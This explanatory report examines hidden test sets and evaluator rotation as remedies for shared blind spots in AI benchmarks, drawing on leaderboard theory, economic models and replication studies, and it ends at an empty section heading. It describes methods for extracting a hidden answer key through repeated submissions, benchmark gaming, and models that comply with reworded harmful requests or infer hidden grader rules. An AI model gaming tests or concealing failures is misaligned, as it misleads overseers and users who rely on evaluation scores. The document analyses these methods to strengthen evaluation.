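# Hidden test sets and rotating evaluators as remedies for shared blind spots in AI testing

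## Why a shared test can mislead everyone, and what the two remedies change

Competing AI developers rely on many of the same tests and outside testers, so one flaw can mislead all of them at once. Hidden test sets and evaluator rotation are two proposed remedies. A hidden test set is a set of questions and answers that the tester never publishes. Rotation means regularly replacing the test or the people who run it. Both ideas are older than AI. Examination boards lock up their papers, and many countries require companies to change their lead auditor or audit firm after a set number of years.

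### Benchmarks, leaderboards and evaluators

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems or, for AI agents, whole jobs such as fixing a program. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices.

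Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents carry out on a computer, shows how rivals come to share a test. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sponsored it, and its leaderboard compares models from Anthropic and OpenAI with Grok and GLM. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI support the leaderboard runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Sharing a test suits everyone because customers can make little of a score without a competitor's score on the same test, and good tests are expensive to write. Companies that compare models then combine the results. Artificial Analysis, for example, combines nine evaluations into a single index, so a flaw in any of them affects the overall score.

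Developers share evaluators too. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It also lists Amazon as a past partner. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its four assessors. The overlap is not surprising, because probably few organisations qualify. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand frontier models and hold no equity in the company, and it must also trust them with commercial secrets.

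A shared blind spot is a failure that several developers miss because they rely on the same tests, methods or testers. If five developers used five independent tests, a flaw in one test would tend to show up as a disagreement between results, but if they all use the same test, the flaw can shift all five scores together and go unnoticed.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 work on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The familiar version comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 discussion of examinations. The glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo) gives it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a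 good measure".

A benchmark score stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly, and it is useful only while the two rise and fall together. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways developers raise the score without a matching gain in ability once the score is the goal: they train on public data that includes the questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to the tastes of the people who rate it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this with teaching to the test in schools, because the benchmark ends up measuring "familiarity with its own structure". When all developers use the same test, they all have a reason to game it and to copy tricks that work for other companies.

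The law describes a tendency but not its size, and the distortion can be close to zero. *GIM* (2026) found that the public and private parts of its benchmark ranked 47 model configurations in almost the same order, with a correlation of about 0.97.

### Leaks, tuning and omission

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on text from the web and a question posted there is liable to end up in the training data. Testers can sometimes detect this afterwards, as *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual skill, points out, but they cannot undo it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the clearest sign, which is that some models answer one test question and then write out the next ones in order, in one case including a typo from the original. A leak can also happen during the test,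 if an agent with web access finds the questions and answers online. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) discusses this as search-time contamination.

A developer can fit a model to a test without seeing a single question. Suppose a team tries ten training recipes, scores each on the benchmark, keeps the best and repeats this every week for a year. The benchmark has then shaped the model through its scores alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. Developers can tune more directly by writing look-alike questions, drilling the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the word "benchmaxxing" for that. Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two unnamed models, has no fixed list of questions to leak. Even so, Meta reportedly tried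 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the strongest, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

Leaks and tuning push scores up, but even a score earned without cheating can mislead if the test omits the failure that matters. *Machine Psychometrics* mentions models that refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply when the wording changes slightly. A safety test that contained only the first wording would pass such a model and every rival with the same weakness. *Why machines will still not rule the world* makes the statistical point that a fixed benchmark is a sample from one distribution of tasks, so a high score on it cannot show how a model will perform when the distribution shifts.

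Omissions are hard to find because the list of possible tests is endless. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that after Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic said "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful evaluation ideas. Some evaluators now look for omissions deliberately. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December 2026, in which the nonprofit's staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting the grader instead of doing the task).

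Saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish the best models, is a separate problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes it from contamination and from doubt about what a benchmark measures. A test may saturate without any leaks, simply because the models have become good at the subject.

### What secrecy takes out of a score

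To see how these effects add up, suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind. The published test has 500 such questions, and a fifth of them leaked into the training data. The model gets all the leaked questions right, including the 40% it could not have solved unaided, which adds 8 points to its score (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08). Practice with the test's format adds 4 points, and luck adds 1. The tester then writes 500 new questions to the same design and keeps them hidden.

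| Part of the score | Published questions | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at this kind of task | 60 | 60 |
| Recall of leaked questions | 8 | 0 |
| Practice with the format | 4 | 4 |
| Chance | +1 | −2 |
| Score | 73 | 62 |

The public–private gap is the difference between the two scores, 11 points. Secrecy accounts for 8 of those points, and luck accounts for the other 3. With 500 questions, the standard error from luck is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points, and a longer test would shrink it whether or not the questions were secret. The 4 points from format practice are included in both scores, so they do not appear in the gap. A small gap is therefore decent evidence against large-scale recall, but very weak evidence against tuning.

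Repeated attempts let a developer get a higher score by chance. If it submits 27 versions of equal ability, and their random errors are independent, the best one will score on average about two standard errors above its true level, here more than 4 points. Hiding the questions does not prevent this if the developer still sees the scores. The table has no row for what the test omits. If the test lacks reworded harmful requests, neither 73 nor 62 measures how the model handles them.

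### Grades of secrecy

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) and its design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does). Secrecy usually applies to the content, and it comes in degrees.

- Published. Anyone can read the questions and answers, find mistakes in them and train on them. Epoch AI, a research group, noted in 2025 that the tasks of the first Terminal-Bench stood on a public website together with worked solutions. The files carried a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that helps people check whether they have entered training data.
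- Answers withheld. The questions are public and the tester keeps the answer key. Developers cannot copy the key, but they can pay experts to work out the answers, and then train on those.
- Semi-private. The tester publishes nothing, yet sends the questions to the developer's servers whenever it tests a model there. The developer may log them. *M-GATE* keeps its test set behind a public leaderboard and releases only sample questions; such a set is semi-private whenever the model under test runs on its developer's machines.
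- Fully private. The questions never leave the tester's control, so the model has to come to them. Developers hand over a copy of the model, or both sides use a sealed environment from which neither can copy. ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, has kept semi-private and fully private sets side by side.
- Used once and then released. Each question counts in one round only, after which the tester publishes it. Outsiders can check the test afterwards, and the tester has to pay for new questions every time.

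The semi-private grade has no close counterpart in school examinations. Truong and colleagues contrast it with the SAT, the American college admission test. A student leaves the SAT remembering a few questions, but testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending it the full text, so one logging mistake could expose the whole set.

"Hidden" is also used, confusingly, to mean that an AI agent can't see the grading program while it works, as in many agent tests. Terminal-Bench runs the agent and the grader in separate software containers, which blocks many ways of cheating. But the project develops its tasks in the open, so the grading rules can end up in a later model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example from a task to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions set no limits on the voices, but when the researchers asked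 Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grader checked. Separating the agent from the grader doesn't protect a test against what the model learned before the run.

Secrecy can also make omissions harder to find, since outsiders who might have noticed a missing kind of question cannot read the test. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a test's content private but publishing its design. That should help, though a published design is less detailed than the questions themselves. A reader may learn from it that a test covers harmful requests, but not that all of those requests use the same wording.

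### Replacing the test and replacing the evaluator

"Rotation" can mean changing the evaluators or changing the tests. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for measuring AI's effect on firms and industries, contains an "Evaluator Rotation Protocol" that changes the tests. Once the five leading models solve an average of more than 90% of a benchmark, the index drops it in the next annual cycle. The replacement must differ in kind from the remaining benchmarks, an independent laboratory must validate it, and its scores must track performance on real work. The old and new versions of the index overlap for 90 days so that the series can continue, much as statisticians link consumer price indices when the basket of goods changes.

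Replacing a test is meant to fix leaks, tuning and saturation. New questions have not had time to leak, and developers have not yet tuned to them. Terminal-Bench has been replaced repeatedly, with a first version in May 2025 and a harder one that November, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Terminal-Bench reports that between versions 2.1 and 3.0, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 83.8% to 33.8%, while its lead over the same company's Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. The new version restored the test's ability to separate models. The drop does not show how much of the old score came from familiarity, because the new tasks were designed to be harder and more varied. Terminal-Bench 4.0 then removed eight tasks, two of them because every current model family always solved them and two because their solutions had become public.

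A new test from the same team may miss what the old one missed. Replacing the evaluator is meant to address both this problem and closeness between tester and developer. A new team brings its own habits and suspicions, which matter most when evaluators choose how to test. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work of this kind, in which outside teams "apply their own methods". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check. The disclosure establishes that these ties exist, but not that they have changed any finding.

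Gyges also objects that METR's authority depends on Anthropic's permission. Rotation would not change this, since a successor would need the same permission. Transluce works under comparable terms at OpenAI, which approves the embedded staff and decides on their requests for further access. A new evaluator also would not help much if it ran the old evaluator's tests.

Truong and colleagues argue that testers must keep renewing hidden questions or limit how often models are tested on them, because repeated testing erodes their secrecy. This complicates a change of evaluator. If the outgoing team hands over its hidden questions, more people have seen them and the new team inherits their gaps. If the new team writes its own, nobody can compare this year's scores with last year's unless both tests run side by side for a while.

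## What theory and simulation predict about secret tests

A hidden test set can lose its value even if no question leaks. Every score depends on the hidden answers, so anyone who receives a score learns something about them. Suppose a test has 120 yes/no questions and a secret answer key. A developer submits a list of answers and gets 60 right. It then changes its answer to the first question, resubmits and gets 61, so the new answer must be correct. A score of 59 would have meant that the original answer was correct. By doing the same for each remaining question, the developer can work out the whole key in 121 submissions.

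A tester would notice anyone doing this. But adaptive overfitting is a slower, less deliberate version of the same thing, and there are mathematical results on how fast it can happen.

### Fixed and adaptive submissions

In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt studied the problem on Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions. Kaggle gives competitors the questions but withholds the answers. A public leaderboard ranks teams by their scores on part of the answer key, and Kaggle saves the rest to pick the winners at the end.

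Suppose the n test questions are a random sample from a large pool, and call a submission's average on the whole pool its true score. If a developer chooses k submissions before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one test score differs from its true score by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this bound to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)), which grows very slowly with k. On 4,000 questions, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one submission and 4.7 for a million.

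The formula assumes that the submissions have nothing to do with the particular questions in the sample. That stops being true once a developer uses earlier scores to choose its next submission, and the error can then reach the order of √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k lists of random yes/no answers.
2. Throw away every list that scores below 50%.
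3. For each question, take the majority answer among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

The surviving lists are right, by luck, on an average of about 50.6% of the 4,000 questions. Combining them by vote produces a higher score on those questions, for the same reason that a large jury of barely competent jurors tends to reach the right verdict. On new questions, the combined entry does no better than chance. Only the last submission depends on any scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the result.

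The table compares the two kinds of error on 4,000 questions. The middle column uses the formula above, and the last column uses a normal approximation to the vote.

| Submissions (k) | Error if fixed in advance (95% confidence) | Points gained by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 31 |

Rounding the scores hardly helps. The attack works as long as the rounding is finer than 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. Hiding the questions as well as the answers doesn't stop the attack either, in principle. A developer could submit models that each use a different fixed rule to turn a question's text into a random answer, and then submit one that takes a majority vote of the rules that scored best. Limits on the number of tests, such as those on ARC-AGI's hidden sets, help because they keep k small.

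Luck matters most on small tests. With 120 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/120), or about 4.6 points. The best of 100 equally good, independent entries will on average score 2.5 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. The attack inflates the score more. If the developer submitted 100 sets of random guesses, discarded those that scored below 50%, and combined the rest by majority vote, the result would score about 70%, or 20 points too high.

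Real entries are rarely independent. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so a lucky draw of questions raises all their scores together. Only luck they do not share can put one version ahead. If the correlation between entries is ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 reduces the 11 points to about 5. Blum and Hardt found strong correlation among the top 50 entries in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and attributed it to related models failing on much the same photos.

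The attack shows how bad overfitting can get, but typical cases seem to be much milder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because competitors who use the score only to check whether a new entry clearly beats the last one learn very little from it.

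### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt turned this observation into a rule for leaderboards called the Ladder. The leaderboard stores each competitor's best score so far. If a new entry beats it by more than a set margin, the competitor sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old score and can't tell whether the new entry was slightly better or much worse.

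This works because it limits how much competitors can learn from the feedback. With a margin of 5 points, a score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries a competitor sends. By Blum and Hardt's counting argument, the feedback on 1,000 entries fits into about 360 bits, whereas 1,000 ordinary scores on a 4,000-question test could carry up to 12,000 bits. The number of possible feedback histories is therefore small enough for the bound for fixed submissions to cover every entry a competitor might send.

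With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test questions, whatever the competitor does, so the error again grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. Because of the cube root, a tester who wants to halve the error needs about eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many under ordinary sampling. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can beat √(log(k)/n), even when competitors fix their submissions in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between these bounds with a randomised version whose error is of the order of 1/n^0.4. Hardt points out that improving on this would mean progress on a more general problem that researchers had been unable to solve for years.

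These guarantees are weak for small tests. With 120 questions, 1/n^(1/3) is 20 percentage points before any constants or logarithms, and Hardt's rate is about 15. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, 2016) adapts the Ladder for competitions with little data, using a different statistical test that also works with any scoring measure.

In practice the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt ran their attack against 4,000 hidden answers. The ordinary leaderboard became badly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder stayed within the error expected from that many random entries. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality competition, and the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. The few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest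 competitors, but it is not evidence that the Ladder fixes overfitting in real competitions, because the photo-quality competition had hardly any.

Both experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its margin from how much the new entry's results differ, question by question, from the old one's. The margin corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call this mostly a heuristic, since a significance test loses its usual meaning when competitors adapt to earlier results.

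The Ladder protects against each competitor separately, so a competitor with several accounts can learn more about the hidden test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of accounts to compensate. A developer that tests unreleased models under several names would have the same advantage, as would companies that pooled their results.

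The Ladder's other limit is that it reports only the best score so far. This lets it avoid the problem that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. But people who compare AI models usually want a score for each one, including a cheaper model that does worse than its predecessor. If a leaderboard ran the Ladder separately for each company, it would show the predecessor's score for that model.

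### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, asked how an analyst can keep checking ideas against the same hidden data. (A holdout is data that the analyst sets aside for checking.) Their main method, Thresholdout, uses a training set that the analyst can study freely and a hidden holdout set from the same pool. Each time the analyst proposes a model, the algorithm does the following:

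1. It compares the model's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which the algorithm blurs with random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

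The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. Here the members are the hidden questions. No single question greatly affects the published statistics, so the analyst cannot use them to fit a model to particular questions.

Dwork and colleagues used data with no pattern to show the danger of reusing a holdout. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes most strongly correlated with the label in the training set, keeping only those whose correlation also held up in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the reused holdout. Thresholdout prevented this false discovery, though the accuracy it reported could still be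 off by up to 4 points, the threshold they had chosen. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the method can answer exponentially many queries in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, treats the n² cap as a limitation. The theorem's constants are a bigger obstacle in practice. Suppose a tester wants to answer 100 queries to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10 overfitted queries. The theorem, read literally, requires about 55 million hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues do not intend its values to be used directly, and their own experiment used looser settings that the proof does not cover.

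Even with better constants, Thresholdout would suit AI benchmarks poorly, because it saves its budget by relying on the training score whenever it can. If the open set is a published benchmark that the model has memorised, the training and hidden scores will disagree almost every time, and the budget will run out after a few tests. A tester could set a very large budget but would then need many more questions.

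Even if either defence worked perfectly, it would guarantee only that the published score is close to the true score on the pool the questions came from, so neither helps with failures that the pool omits.

### The economic case for opacity

Economists have studied whether keeping a test's contents secret changes how people prepare for it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which parts of a subject the examiners would ask about, so that they would have to study all of it.

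Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, argue for randomness instead of secrecy. In their model, a university admits students by a single score. Students can raise their scores by cramming, which takes effort and does not make them better qualified. The university publishes its admission rule first, and the students respond.

In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100 and a student is qualified at 50 or above. Gaining each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of a place. If the university publishes a cutoff of 50, students at 48 and 49 will cram and get in. A cutoff of 52 works better, because students at 50 and 51 will cram to reach it, while a student at 49 would need effort equal to the full value of a place. Every decision is then correct, but if there is one student at each score, the two who crammed have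 together wasted effort equal to the value of one place.

Suppose the university instead admits a random third of students who score 49, a random two-thirds of those who score 50, and everyone who scores 51 or more. An extra point then raises a student's chances by at most a third, which is only enough to offset the effort of earning it, so nobody has a reason to cram. The university makes two-thirds of a mistake on average, a smaller loss than the effort students wasted before. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general conditions on the effort needed to raise a score, nobody games the most efficient random rule.

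In this scheme the rule is public and only the random draw is unknown. Braverman and Garg dismiss secret rules as impractical because information leaks over time and people increasingly want such rules to be open. Truong and colleagues nevertheless apply the result to AI, comparing the random rule to a hidden test that changes between runs, so the same model may get a different score each time.

The comparison assumes that there is only one score to raise and that raising it is pure gaming. Memorising leaked answers fits the second assumption well, but practising on realistic programming tasks does not, because it probably makes the model better at programming.

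Random rules are also unstable. Once students stop cramming, their scores are no longer inflated, and the university would make fewer mistakes with a sharp cutoff at 50. But if students expect it to switch back, they start cramming again, so a random rule works only if the university can commit to it. A tester has a similar incentive to switch. Drawing a small random sample of questions for each run may discourage developers from tuning to the test, but once they stop, the tester would get a more precise score by using every question it has. Braverman and Garg add that when there are many universities, each has little reason to keep a random rule for the good of the whole system. The same may be true of many competing benchmarks.

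Ederer and colleagues study the more familiar kind of secrecy, in which people know what the test measures but not how much each part will count. In their model, an employer wants an employee to work on two tasks. One task is easier for the employee, and only the employee knows which. If the employer publishes a formula that makes pay proportional to measured performance on each task, the employee will put too much effort into the easy task. They show that no such formula, and no menu of formulas for the employee to choose from, can get both types of employee to work on both tasks.

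The opaque alternative is to announce two formulas and choose between them at random, without revealing the choice until the work is done. Suppose one formula gives coding a weight of 80% and safety 20%, and the other reverses the weights. If a developer puts all ten units of its effort into coding, it will earn either 8 or 2. If it splits them evenly, it will earn 5 either way. The average is the same, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort unless coding is much easier for it.

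The scheme exposes people to more risk, and the employer has to pay them for accepting it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better in any of three cases:

- The employee has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The employee does not mind risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer does not value balanced effort enough.

Opacity works best when the employee is strongly averse to risk and only slightly prefers one task. It also helps if the measurement errors on the two tasks are small or highly correlated.

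Some of these conditions seem to fit AI testing. A developer knows much better than any tester which abilities it can easily improve, and users want models that are both capable and safe. Risk aversion is harder to judge. A company whose funding depends on its next release may worry a lot about an unlucky weighting, but one with a dozen products may not, and secret weights would then make little difference.

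Other models favour openness more clearly. According to a summary by Truong and colleagues, Ghalme and colleagues (2021) calculated a "price of opacity" and found that hiding a fixed rule can make its decisions less accurate, particularly when the people who set the rule don't know what others believe it is. In a 2022 model by Bechavod and colleagues, people who share their results can work out a hidden rule together, so groups with different information differ in how much they can improve. A large AI developer that has tested many models would have a similar advantage over a newcomer. Transparency also looks better when effort produces real improvement, because people can see what to improve.

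Truong and colleagues also distinguish hiding a rule from not having decided on it. Developers can try to guess or discover the pass mark for a safety grade if the tester has already fixed it, but nothing can leak if the tester has said only that there will be one. Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1998 that when a contract cannot cover every aspect of performance, it is often best to leave some of the aspects it could cover unspecified too.

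Bentham's argument suggests a benefit missing from the statistical work. If developers don't know which failures a test covers, they have a reason to fix failures it doesn't cover. But a tester would have to hide the list of topics, which is part of the design that Truong and colleagues want published. The benefit also depends on developers thinking of the failure, so uncertainty about the test will not reveal one that both they and the tester have overlooked.

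### A simulated evaluation market

The economic models have one tester and one kind of response. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market, with six AI developers, an evaluator, the news media, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each run has 40 rounds, each representing a month. Developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and then the consumers, regulator and funders react. The developers, funders and regulator are controlled by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

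Every model in the simulation has a level of ability in each of six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools). A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus noise. Developers never see the exact weights, but they estimate them and revise their estimates as scores come in. The market starts with four benchmarks and ends with 13.

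Dave and colleagues ran this market under five secrecy conditions:

- All benchmarks are public.
- Eight are public, three partly private and two private, roughly as in the real market of 2024–2025.
- Most are private.
- All are private.
- The benchmarks report scores as private ones do, but with the same weights as the public versions. This is a control.

They then measured the difference between each benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matches best. Unlike the public–private gap, this difference reflects how well a model serves its users. In the runs with language models, making all benchmarks private narrowed the difference on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The difference on these three widened in all ten runs. In the control condition, the difference on each benchmark widened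 in 40–70% of runs, about what chance would produce.

The simulation represents secrecy by weighting the six abilities somewhat differently in the hidden version of a benchmark than in the public version. It contains no individual questions that could leak, so the different weights stand in for all the ways in which hidden and published questions can differ. Clinical Reasoning mainly tests knowledge, with a weight of 0.65 on knowledge and 0.20 on reasoning. But the 13 benchmarks as a group reward reasoning more than knowledge, so developers invest more in reasoning. The hidden version of Clinical Reasoning shifts some of the credit from knowledge to reasoning, so scores go up although the models are no better at clinical work.

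Suppose a model's ability is 0.9 in reasoning and 0.6 in knowledge, and the hidden version of a test moves 0.15 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. The model's score rises by 0.15 × (0.9 − 0.6), or 4.5 points, but user satisfaction does not change. On a benchmark that mainly tests a strong ability, the same kind of shift moves weight to weaker abilities and lowers the score. If the score was too high to begin with, this brings it closer to what users experience.

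The simulation does not confirm the economic argument that secrecy helps by changing how people spend their effort. In the rule-based runs, Dave and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of different scoring by scoring the same models with both sets of weights. The difference in scoring accounted for 93–96% of the change, and they detected no effect of secrecy on the models' abilities on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Language models might respond more strongly, but Dave and colleagues did not separate the effects in the language-model runs or prompt any developer to target the hidden weights.

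Secrecy also does not change which benchmarks are used. By the end of a run, consumers put a weight of about 0.22 on safety, while the 13 public benchmarks give it about 0.15 on average. This underweighting is a mild form of omission. The simulation cannot represent the severe form, a failure that nobody tests for, because every ability in it belongs to one of the six areas.

Dave and colleagues say the simulation generates hypotheses and does not predict any real market. They chose the benchmark weights and the direction in which each hidden version differs by hand, and these choices largely determine which benchmarks' gaps widen. When they started the market with a specialist-knowledge benchmark, the gap never widened on Clinical and Legal Reasoning in the rule-based runs, though it still did on Instruction Following. When they counted only consumers who care most about safety, four of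 the 13 results reversed. The language models and the fixed rules agreed on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, but both used the same scoring system, so their agreement does not test that system.

The hypothesis implies that even if nothing has leaked, a hidden test can mislead if its questions call for a different mix of skills from the one it is supposed to measure. Dave and colleagues did not examine whether any real benchmark has this problem. A tester with access to both sets of questions could check by analysing which abilities best predict the scores on each.

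## What comparisons of published and hidden questions show

Testers usually look for the effect of leaks by subtracting a model's score on a matched hidden set from its score on published questions. Several new benchmarks include a hidden part so that testers can track this public–private gap over time. The gap is hard to interpret because two sets of questions are never exactly equally difficult.

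### How the comparison works

Suppose a model scores 74% on the published questions and 66% on the hidden ones. The model may have been trained on some of the published questions, the hidden questions may be harder, or the split may have favored the model by chance. Testing a second model that can't have been trained on the published questions helps to distinguish these explanations. If it also scores 8 points lower on the hidden set, the hidden set is probably just harder. If its gap is only 1 point, exposure becomes a more likely explanation for the first model's other 7. This subtraction is rough, since harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same amount. A model that gets nearly everything right may lose 2 points where a weaker one loses 8.

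Testers have three main ways to get a matched set. They can write one large pool of questions and split it at random, which makes the two parts equally hard on average, though any particular split may be uneven. They can write a new set years later by following the original instructions, which may leave out details that affected the difficulty. Or they can make small changes to the published questions so that a memorised answer no longer works. This takes little work, but the changes may make the questions harder.

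Benchmark designers don't always try to match the published and hidden sets. SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark run by the data company Scale AI, takes some of its private tasks from companies' own code, so a lower score on those tasks may only mean that the code is less familiar or more complicated.

Testers also have to run the published and hidden questions the same way, including with the same settings, the same grader and, for some tests, on the same date. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which agents use live online services such as search engines, maps and databases. These services change from month to month, so a tester who ran the published and hidden halves at different times could find a gap in scores that had nothing to do with the models.

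A hidden half is also expensive, because the tester pays for questions that nobody else can use. Each MCP-Atlas task took 4.6 hours of expert labour, and 500 of them are private. Each question in *GIM*, Meta's benchmark of everyday reasoning problems, took about 11 hours, and 205 are private. Each hidden set therefore took roughly 2,300 hours of work.

### ImageNet, Kaggle and school arithmetic

The best-known early comparison concerned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 researchers had spent most of a decade tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures, and many suspected that much of the apparent progress was adaptive overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered photographs from Flickr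 and paid crowd workers to check the labels. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images than on the original ones. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues concluded from the pattern across models that the drops, despite their size, came from the new images being a little harder rather than from overfitting. If overfitting to the old images had caused the drops, later improvements on the old test should have carried over less and less to the new one. Instead, the models ranked in almost the same order on both tests, and each extra point on the old test went with slightly more than one extra point on the new one.

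Recht and colleagues also showed how sensitive the result was to the choice of images. Crowd workers had picked out the pictures that fitted a given label, so every image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. The same models were tested on two new sets of images from the same source. Accuracy was about 12 points lower on average than on the old test when the new images matched its selection frequencies, but about 2 points higher on the set made up of the images that workers picked most often.

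*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that even the matched version was not properly matched. Each image's frequency came from a small number of workers, so it depended a good deal on chance. Some harder images had high measured frequencies because they had drawn generous workers, and selecting on the measured frequency let too many of them in. Correcting for this explained most of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained.

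Kaggle's competitions avoid this problem because the public leaderboard and the final ranking use two parts of the same answer key. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs and colleagues, compared the two scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The attacks described in the previous section are possible, but ordinary competitors do not seem to carry them out by accident.

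These two studies provide reassuring evidence about adaptive overfitting but much less evidence about leaks. ImageNet's test labels were available to anyone, but researchers by convention did not train on them. Kaggle withheld the answers to both parts. Accidental leaks became a much bigger concern with language models.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to compare with GSM8K, a published test of school word problems. The writers were people who did not use language models. The researchers kept the new problems private and checked that the two tests were similar in how many people could solve the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

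Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and within several model families nearly every model size showed a gap. The most advanced models showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues also measured how readily each model would generate GSM8K's text. Models that did so more readily tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This correlation is better evidence of memorisation than the gap alone, because it would not appear if the new problems were just slightly harder. Even the models with the largest gaps could solve many problems they had never seen.

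### MCP-Atlas and its gaps by developer

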